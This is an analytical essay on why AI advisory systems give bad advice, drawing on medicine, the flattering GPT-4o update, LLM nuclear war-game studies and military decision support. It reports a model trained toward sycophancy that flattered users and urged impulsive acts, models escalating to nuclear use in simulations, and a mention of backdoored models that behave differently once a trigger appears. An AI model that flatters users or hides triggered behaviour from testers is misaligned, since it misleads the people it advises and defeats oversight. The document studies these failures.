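The use of cost as a label was visible in a hospital's ordinary records, and the developer could change the label without waiting for new conditions. At Minab, an up-to-date image of the school would have revealed the error. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 could have helped by correcting the main record, without redesigning the software that ranked targets.

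Choosing the wrong repair can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of reward. Improving the model of the world would normally help, but if the model of reward is biased, it may instead make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

One experiment by Pan and colleagues shows a small effect of this kind. Software set the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic, and its reward left out the political cost. When the researchers gave the software better information about infections by increasing testing, its score on the stated reward stayed about the same, but its results on the true objective tended to get slightly worse.

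### Where the reply fails

The difference between a wrong goal and a proxy outside its range is partly a matter of degree. In the regret experiments, the share of levels that separated the proxy from the goal went from 0.001% to 10%, while the reward stayed the same. One could fairly call those levels unusual at 0.001%, but at 10% they are part of ordinary conditions. No particular percentage marks the change, so two investigators could draw the line in different places without either being wrong.

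The distinction is also hard to draw when a rule combines a judgement about harm with an estimate of the facts. The hypothetical Patriot classifier flags 99% of missiles and 1% of friendly aircraft. Firing at everything it flags would make sense if missing a missile were 1,000 times as bad as hitting an aircraft, even with 4,000 aircraft for every missile. It would also make sense if the two mistakes were equally bad and there were as many missiles as aircraft.

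The rule is the same in both cases, so an investigator who sees only the rule cannot tell whether its designers put too low a value on friendly lives or expected too few friendly aircraft. The distinction between goals and facts still exists, but the investigator lacks the evidence to apply it. Designers could preserve that evidence by recording their estimates of harm and probability separately.

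The distinction is even harder to apply to trained networks, because people may not be able to find a goal and a picture of the world in separate parts of the network. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. If that happened in CoinRun, the agent was still pursuing coins but misread the level. If it recognised the coin and ran past it anyway, it had learned the wrong goal. Moving the coin in some training levels could fix either problem, so a successful fix doesn't show which one the agent had.

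Their formal test, which compares reward-maximising with following a fixed procedure, doesn't settle the question either. On artificial routes through a small grid, it gave a 99.99% probability that a route to the goal's old position came from a reward-maximiser, and a 6.7% probability for a route that wandered at random after a change in starting position. But an agent that mistakenly placed the goal at its old position would take the same route as one that preferred the old position. The test also becomes impractical in large environments.

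The CoinRun agent may not have had a single goal. It consisted of two networks, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The second network gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall at the end passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the estimated reward was highest just before the wall. The network that chose actions had learned to go right, while the other had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall.

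*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer can state a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise it badly. These two faults may be impossible to separate without good training records. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice. If they did, the feedback was at fault rather than the model's generalisation.

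## Language models as advisers in medicine and war games

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly on people's ratings, as it did with InstructGPT. By spring 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and the company had noticed that they were asking it for deeply personal advice. A large language model becomes an adviser in three steps, the last two of which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes:

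1. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The result, called a base model, continues any text plausibly. It might continue a medical question with an answer, or with a second question from another patient.
2. They train it further on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models.
3. They use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely.

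The reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like the response. The objective is a weighted combination of these signals. It is a proxy for good advice, because responses are usually rated before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

The design situation of a sepsis model is a hospital ward, but a user can ask a general-purpose model about anything. It is more useful to define the general-purpose model's design situation as the range of prompts that developers used in training and testing than as every question anyone might type. Under the broader definition, a proxy could never be outside its range, and every bad objective would be a wrong goal. OpenAI lists tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and safety, including questions about health and suicide. Outsiders can rarely see the prompts,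 so the boundary may be hard to find.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what pleased them even when that was dishonest. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

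OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second account, published on 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift.

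An example with hypothetical scores shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the model can give a frank or a flattering reply, and training favours whichever has the higher total reward.

| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

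The two replies score the same when approval has a third of the weight. Below that weight, the approval signal does no visible harm, so a developer might conclude that adding a little more is safe.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. These users seemed to like it. But the test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, on which a model trained to win approval should do well. The RISED framework for health-care software would have ruled out these ratings because they were not independent of the training signal.

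Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update was mainly a case of a wrong goal. OpenAI had changed the model while its users stayed much the same, and the flattery appeared in their ordinary conversations. Knowing more about a user's life would not have helped the model much if training rewarded agreement regardless of the facts.

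Approval is arguably also a proxy used outside the range where it works. It may be a fair guide to whether a recipe or a piece of code is good, but a poor guide to the quality of advice for someone who is angry or frightened. OpenAI admits that personal advice had not been a primary focus, but people were already asking for it when the company added the new signal, so this use was foreseeable.

Both accounts come from the company, which describes the findings in the second as an early assessment. The timing is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings in particular did, because neither account reports an experiment that removed the update's changes one at a time.

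### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. The trial ran from August to October 2024 and included an earlier version of GPT-4o. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

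The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers counted a list of conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

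The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

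Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell from 94.9% when the models had the full scenario to about 69% in their conversations with participants, and then to at most 34.5% in the participants' answers. More than half of the drop therefore came after the model had suggested a relevant condition.

The earlier loss arose largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

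The later loss arose because people had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the suggestions.

### Tests that leave out the patient

The formula for the user's loss includes only the loss from following the system's recommendation, r. If the user does d instead, there is a further loss of U(r, c) − U(d, c). Much of the loss in this trial was of that kind. Similarly, the consoles on the Vincennes showed the correct altitude, but the crew acted on something else.

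The models clearly misread the situation when people sent incomplete messages, since the same models were far better at naming conditions when they had all the facts. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, which shows a limit of competence and is little evidence about their goals.

Exam scores were the clearest example of a failed proxy. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on 236 relevant questions from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but people using it for the same condition had a success rate below 20%. An exam question supplies all the facts and asks for one answer. The score may be a reasonable measure of medical knowledge, but it is no longer a good guide to usefulness when the patient has to supply the facts and interpret the reply.

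Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not solve this. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated results for each scenario were also unrelated to how well real people identified conditions in it.

So the trial mostly supports the view that developers had tested a sound objective in the wrong setting. A wrong goal could still have contributed, though the trial did not test this. Doctors ask questions before giving advice, and if raters preferred immediate answers over clarifying questions, training would have rewarded the model for guessing.

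The participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe their problems more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them would also do better.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers cannot run a trial like this on real wars, so they put language models in charge of simulated ones. Military staff already use such models in planning, including Claude in Maven. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may still shape the assessments and options those people receive.

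Two studies from 2024 shaped later work. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and scored how far they escalated over time. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended the method to other risks. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the US and China that had no nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

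In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

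The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne assigned each action a number, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or above (limited nuclear use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (threat to strike cities) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
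| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of games and 850 in 76%. Some of the fighting became less intense, but no model ever chose any of the eight actions below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It covers every action numbered 450 or above, including two threats, at 850 and 950. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would be counted with models that had fired nuclear weapons.

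Accidents also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of turning into one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the accident rule raised both choices to 1,000. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the accident rule. War on the Rocks is more favourable, and calls the study more carefully caveated than most headlines about it.

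### What the games reward

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a model had a reason to use one before making such threats. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn much of this as they played.

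The scenarios also encouraged escalation. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war in one whose instructions included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", so its choice is weak evidence of what it would recommend to a government that had not already concluded that nuclear action was necessary.

But the rules cannot explain the differences between models. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening to strike cities. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median highest action was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and its share of wins rose from 0% to 75%. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effects of the two.

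*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed one rule at a time. It ran 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 81.3% of those with more players, and 42.5% of those in which players could communicate. When players knew that the game would last exactly 10 periods, every game ended in war. A known ending removes the later rounds in which a player could be punished for attacking, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. These results and Payne's both suggest that a model's aggressiveness in one game is a poor guide to its aggressiveness in a game with different rules.

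### Fiction and wording

A model might also recommend a strike in a game because it treats the scenario as fiction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in a board game about a resource called "oranium". Launching was always the winning move in that game, so a high rate of launches would not show a preference for nuclear war.

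This objection offers limited reassurance about models used as advisers. Military staff run exercises too, and an officer who described a real plan as an exercise might get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Language can also affect the advice. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Payne considered a related objection, that his Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. He replied that each model had played both sides and that the same setting produced very different behaviour. The setting therefore did not determine the results, but it could still have made all three models more willing to escalate.

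### Single questions instead of games

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or a score. They asked each model to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

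Part of the contrast with Payne arises because his figure counts games rather than individual answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being to use nuclear weapons, at least one side would use them in 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, of games, about half of Payne's 95%. The remaining difference is consistent with the objection that his rules rewarded escalation, but the studies also used different scenarios and mostly different models.

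Models often answered the same question differently across runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but had no significant effect on most models.

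An adviser who asks only once would not see this variation. The study does not show whether the models give worse advice than people, because it had no human comparison group and no correct answers to compare theirs with.

Of the three models in Payne's study, it included only GPT-5.2, so it is not a replication either. It replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a different Gemini model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since superseded all three models Payne tested. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, so the rates they report are evidence about particular versions under particular rules.

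### Which fault a nuclear strike would show

If the objective is the territory score in Payne's games, the first diagnostic question has a clear answer. A model that pursued that score perfectly would use nuclear weapons whenever they helped it win, which no sensible government would want even in the crises the games portray. The goal is wrong, but it comes from the game's scoring rather than from the company that trained the model.

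Some of the defeats also involved a misread situation. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown relative restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack on the next turn, but it chose multiple nuclear strikes instead.

Payne suggests that human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the model stops avoiding it when a deadline makes defeat certain. If the ratings were sound, this would resemble goal misgeneralisation, and a test without deadlines would not reveal it. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the cause, because the details of the training are not public.

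## What helps a system or its users notice the error

Payne could only guess why GPT-5.2 stopped avoiding escalation when it faced a deadline. A dispatcher or doctor who receives a recommendation usually knows even less about the system, and if the advice is bad, they need some sign of that before they act on it. Safeguards differ in which signs they can detect. A program that compares today's inputs with past ones may detect a flood, but it will never detect that a tool has been minimising fuel instead of time, because that tool's inputs are normal every day.

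### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

One common method is to measure how far a new input lies from the data a system was built on. Suppose the ambulance router receives traffic speeds on the bridge road and the hill road, which usually rise and fall together.

1. The developers express each speed as a number of standard deviations above or below its past average. Call the results x and y.
2. They measure the correlation between the two, ρ. Here it is 0.9.
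3. For each new pair of speeds, the program calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).
4. It raises a flag if D² is above a limit. If the speeds are normally distributed, a limit of 9.2 flags about 1% of ordinary inputs.

At rush hour, traffic on both roads might be two standard deviations slower than average. D² is then 4.2, and the program raises no flag. In a flood, the bridge road might be just as slow while the hill road is at its average speed. D² is then 21, well above the limit. The flag would give the dispatcher a reason to look at the bridge, even if the router only minimised distance.

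This works only if the speeds are current. If the feed has frozen and the program still receives yesterday's figures, D² will be as low as it was yesterday. A detector of this kind would probably also have passed the record of the school at Minab, because it would have looked like the record of any other naval base. A stale record will almost always look familiar, so only a comparison with newer information can expose it.

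Errors are also harder to notice when several programs are combined. The ICRC warns that one error can cascade through all the functions that follow it. If an image classifier labels a school bus as a military truck, the program that ranks targets receives an ordinary label with no sign of the error. The same problem arose in the inverse reward design experiments when a classifier labelled lava as the target. In war, an enemy may also craft inputs that cause errors, often in ways that operators cannot detect.

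A flag shows only that an input is unusual, and the advice may still be good. For example, a hospital that changes the units on its laboratory reports could set off hundreds of flags when no patient is at risk.

### Declining to advise

A system can also hold back advice when it is unsure. Conformal prediction is a way of deciding when to do so that does not take the model's own confidence at face value:

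1. Developers set aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on and whose correct answers they know.
2. For each case, they take the probability the model gave to the correct answer and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model was far off.
3. They sort the 99 results and use the 95th smallest as a limit.
4. For a new case, the program lists every answer that would fall within the limit. If the list contains exactly one answer, the program recommends it. Otherwise it passes the case to a person.

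If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the program's list of possible answers is mathematically guaranteed to contain the correct one at least 95% of the time. This is an average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher in some of them. If the program gives advice in half of all cases and hands over the rest, and all the errors fall among the cases where it gives advice, 10% of its advice could be wrong. In a hospital where 4% of pneumonia patients have asthma, the program could be wrong about every one of those patients and still meet the guarantee.

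The guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones, so it lapses in a flood or an epidemic, when people most want it. The "correct answer" in step 1 is also just what the records contain. If the label is the cost of care, the method limits how often the program is wrong about cost, and the program will rank a more expensive patient above a sicker one with high confidence.

For language models, a crude version is to ask the same question several times and withhold the advice unless the answers agree. In the test of eight models by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts, so this rule would have withheld an answer to the other 57%, which a staff officer with a deadline might not tolerate for long. Agreement also doesn't prove the advice is good, since a model that training has pushed towards flattery may flatter the user every time.

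### Monitoring for drift

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs examine one case at a time. Drift monitoring compares whole groups of cases, which can reveal a change even if every case in the new group is ordinary. One widely used measure is the population stability index. Analysts sort cases into categories, work out each category's old and new share of the total, and add up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

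over all the categories. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

During the epidemic, the hypothetical hospital went from 300 patients with planned operations to 40, and from 100 acutely ill patients to 200. The share of acutely ill patients rose from 25% to 83%, which gives an index of about 1.6. If the share had risen only to 30%, the index would have been 0.01. The hospital could calculate the index as patients arrived, without waiting to learn who had sepsis, and it would have risen even if the AUC had stayed the same. Doctors could not have used the index to decide whether to believe the extra alerts.

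A check like this would have suited Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day over Iraq, so within a day or two anyone who compared the traffic with the missile attacks the software was meant for could have seen the mismatch. A monitor has much less data in a single flood, where one day's ambulance runs are too few to compare.

Some dangerous changes don't affect the inputs. If a hospital started sending pneumonia patients with asthma home, the same kinds of patients would keep arriving, so the index would stay near zero even as more of those with asthma died. To catch that, the hospital has to monitor outcomes, and it would detect the problem only after patients had been harmed.

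Drift monitoring is even worse than input detection at finding stale records, because a database that nobody updates does not drift. An analyst who compared the Minab entry with the previous year's version would have found them identical and might have been reassured.

### Checking the goal against outcomes

To find a wrong goal, someone has to measure the outcome people care about separately from the one the system optimizes. The audit of the health-care tool did this by counting chronic illnesses among patients with the same score. The audit could have been done at any time, without waiting for conditions to change.

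*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical fault that would suit the same approach, in which training teaches a military tool to prefer targets that are easy to confirm but of little value. The tool would look excellent to anyone who checked only how many of its targets analysts had confirmed. An auditor would need a second measure, such as the value officers gave the same targets before they saw the tool's ranking.

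A randomised trial of the kind van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend can show whether following the advice does any good, which an audit of the label can't. The trial tests the label, the data and the clinicians' response together, so it can catch any of the faults that occur while it runs, but it won't show which one is responsible.

A trial like this would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. A quicker measure, such as the time until a patient receives antibiotics, would again be a proxy. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o was a trial of real use, but it failed to catch the problem because it measured users' approval.

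Many tools already use a cut-off, which can make evidence easier to get. Dell and Querubin could estimate the effects of bombing in Vietnam because planners treated hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold differently. A clinic that enrols everyone above a certain score could compare patients just above and just below it in much the same way, without withholding care from anyone who would otherwise have received it. The comparison is informative only about people near the cut-off.

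War offers fewer chances to check a goal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observed data. An army can therefore test on a range whether an interceptor will reach a missile, but not whether bombing a village will drive recruits to the insurgency.

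### Pilots and a route between storms

If every automatic check fails, the person receiving the advice may still notice that it is poor. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports a test of how well 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, noticed poor advice. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives detailed results for the pilots, who came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots.

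Each pilot had to reroute four flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning tool. Ten pilots used each version:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
- With the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
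- With the automatic version, they had both of these functions, and the computer showed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

The tool gave poor advice on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and the tool automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. A route to the west was better. The tool's goal of finding a short route clear of storms was sound, but it misread the situation because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

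| Pilots out of 10 | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third flight: compared routes in different directions in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third flight: chose the risky eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Automation bias can affect even people who consider alternatives. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored a different direction after the computer suggested a route. Several plotted the western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes in its last third. They then returned to the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as closely. One pilot who chose the eastern route said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western one.

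On the first flight, the tool's design affected what information pilots saw. Pilots in the sketching group had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in and saw how close one leg came to a storm. Six of the ten chose a path farther from the storm. Most of the others looked at the computer's suggestion on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues say they had not predicted this difference.

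The evidence from the third flight is weaker than that from the first. Five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups took the eastern route. If the version made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of those five was in the sketching group. The larger study supports the effect, since Smith et al. conclude that a poor recommendation shown early can strongly influence people towards a poor decision. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the dispatchers' half of the work, which repeated the pilots' experiment exactly.

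Taking the suggestions away would have had drawbacks too. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south around a storm, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the group had not checked the winds. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north. On the third flight, one pilot in the sketching group went so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

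Whether early advice is worthwhile depends on how often it is bad. On the second flight, it saved an average of 3.2 minutes (8 minutes each for four pilots in ten). On the third, it raised the share of pilots who took the risky route by 30 percentage points. Suppose taking that route is as bad as a delay of 1,000 minutes. Early advice then does more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 flight in 95 is like the third. With ten pilots in each group, this is only an illustration, but it shows how a tool can help on nearly every flight and still do more harm than good overall.

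### Soldiers, delayed advice and visible rules

The obvious remedy is to let people think before showing them the computer's answer. The flight-planning research suggested this reduced the harm. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested it in *Weasel* with 18 members of the US Air Force and Army. Their program, Weasel, lists the ways an enemy might position its units, given the terrain, the available intelligence and assumptions about how that enemy fights. Planners use such lists to test their own plans.

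Each subject worked on three scenarios, using a different method for each. In two of the methods, subjects made their own list by hand before seeing Weasel's. They could then choose between the two lists or revise their own. In the third method, they saw Weasel's list first. Two evaluators with Army experience scored the results from 1 to 10.

Weasel improved the lists overall. The gain was large for the 13 less experienced subjects, while the five experts showed no significant change. In the third scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. The average score still did not fall, but some subjects repeated the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in another, and three of the five were experts. Only one subject made the same mistake by hand.

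Four of the five had made their own list before they saw Weasel's, and this did not protect them. Two of the three methods put the subject's own work first, so one would expect three or four of the five to have used those methods anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that delay makes things worse, and five people are too few to show that it has no effect. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the type of error may matter, because an incomplete list could be less dangerous than a single risky route.

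Weasel also provides some evidence about explanations. Every subject received a page listing the program's fixed rules to explain its behaviour, but some still copied the omission. There was no comparison group without the page, so it is unclear whether the page helped. Hayes and colleagues leave open whether displaying the rules makes users better at spotting errors or whether users keep attributing human-like reasoning to the computer.

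They recommend training users to treat such programs as fallible sources of suggestions, much as the Army after 2003 taught Patriot crews to question classifications. They also wonder whether this will always be "an uphill battle".

A person is most useful as a check when they know something the system does not. The pilots knew that summer storms in Texas are volatile, which the tool did not take into account. The officers who approved the strike at Minab had no such extra knowledge if they saw only the same outdated record as the system. The ICRC asks that users be able to compare a system's output with another source of information, and that they have enough time to do so. It notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience", slowing down to gather more information, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

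People are less reliable at catching a wrong goal. The doctors who saw the health-care tool's scores corrected little of its bias. Each referral looked reasonable by itself, and the bias became visible only when researchers compared thousands of patients.

### Limits, expiry dates and certificates

An organisation can also decide in advance where staff may use a system. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision support system, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions change. This mainly guards against using proxies outside the conditions they suit. A town could allow the distance tool in dry weather and forbid it during a flood warning, without redesigning the tool.

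Limits on a system's use are hard to keep to. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode, but crews were using that mode in combat seven years later. CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on these tools in extreme situations, when they are willing to take more risk. A written limit is most likely to rule out using the tools in those situations.

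A supplier can also try to limit how its system is used. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its technology for fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, and the dispute went to court. Even if Anthropic had secured those terms, they would not have covered a list of targets that people approve.

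An expiry date on each record is the natural safeguard against stale data. Suppose 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without a check, about 10% of the records would be wrong. If planners accept at most a 0.1% chance that a target is civilian, the threshold in the Minab example, each record would have to expire after about five weeks. Staff could not recheck a whole database that often, but they could recheck the targets for one operation shortly before it began.

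If nobody acts, a target with a warning stays on the list, while a target past its expiry date comes off until someone has checked it. The commanders who bypassed the warnings before Minab might have overridden expiry dates too, but they would have had to decide to do so for each site.

CSET also calls for regular certification of the units that use these systems, and for official qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations. Repeating the certification matters because, as the ICRC points out, systems based on machine learning can be updated continuously during use, so an earlier certification may have been based on a version no longer in use.

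Certification can reveal a wrong goal only if the tests include situations where that goal leads to bad advice. For example, Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a tool rewarded for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" might do badly against an enemy using irregular tactics. They propose testing tools on realistic simulated "military ranges", with time pressure and a risk of escalation. They also warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but differently once a trigger appears in use. Even monthly certification could miss this if the testers did not know the trigger.

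CSET also thinks each unit should have an officer who records errors and harm. These records would help with misread situations, which tend to end in something visible, such as a missed turn or a lost aircraft. But the officer may never record a wrong goal, because nobody may have an incident to report, as was the case at the hospital when the health-care tool passed over a sick patient.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

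According to AP, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out decision support. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which would include a system like Patriot, but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks possible actions.

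They think this gap comes from the mistaken assumption that software preserves human judgment as long as a person authorises the attack. By then, the software may already have determined which options the person sees. The flight-planning results support this, since the pilots kept full authority over the route and the tool still affected their choices.

The law already covers what the directive leaves out. The ICRC holds that international humanitarian law requires people to make the legal judgments in an attack and to take all feasible precautions. Relying solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet that standard. The directive could add a procedure that staff must follow before an attack, whereas a ruling on whether an attack was lawful often comes afterwards.

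Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive so that one named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, and so that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Accountability gives the named person a reason to ask questions but no new information, and repeated reviews did not save the school at Minab. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose keeping logs and readable traces of a system's reasoning. These might be more useful for distinguishing a bad objective from a false picture of the facts, provided the traces reflect how the system actually reached its output.

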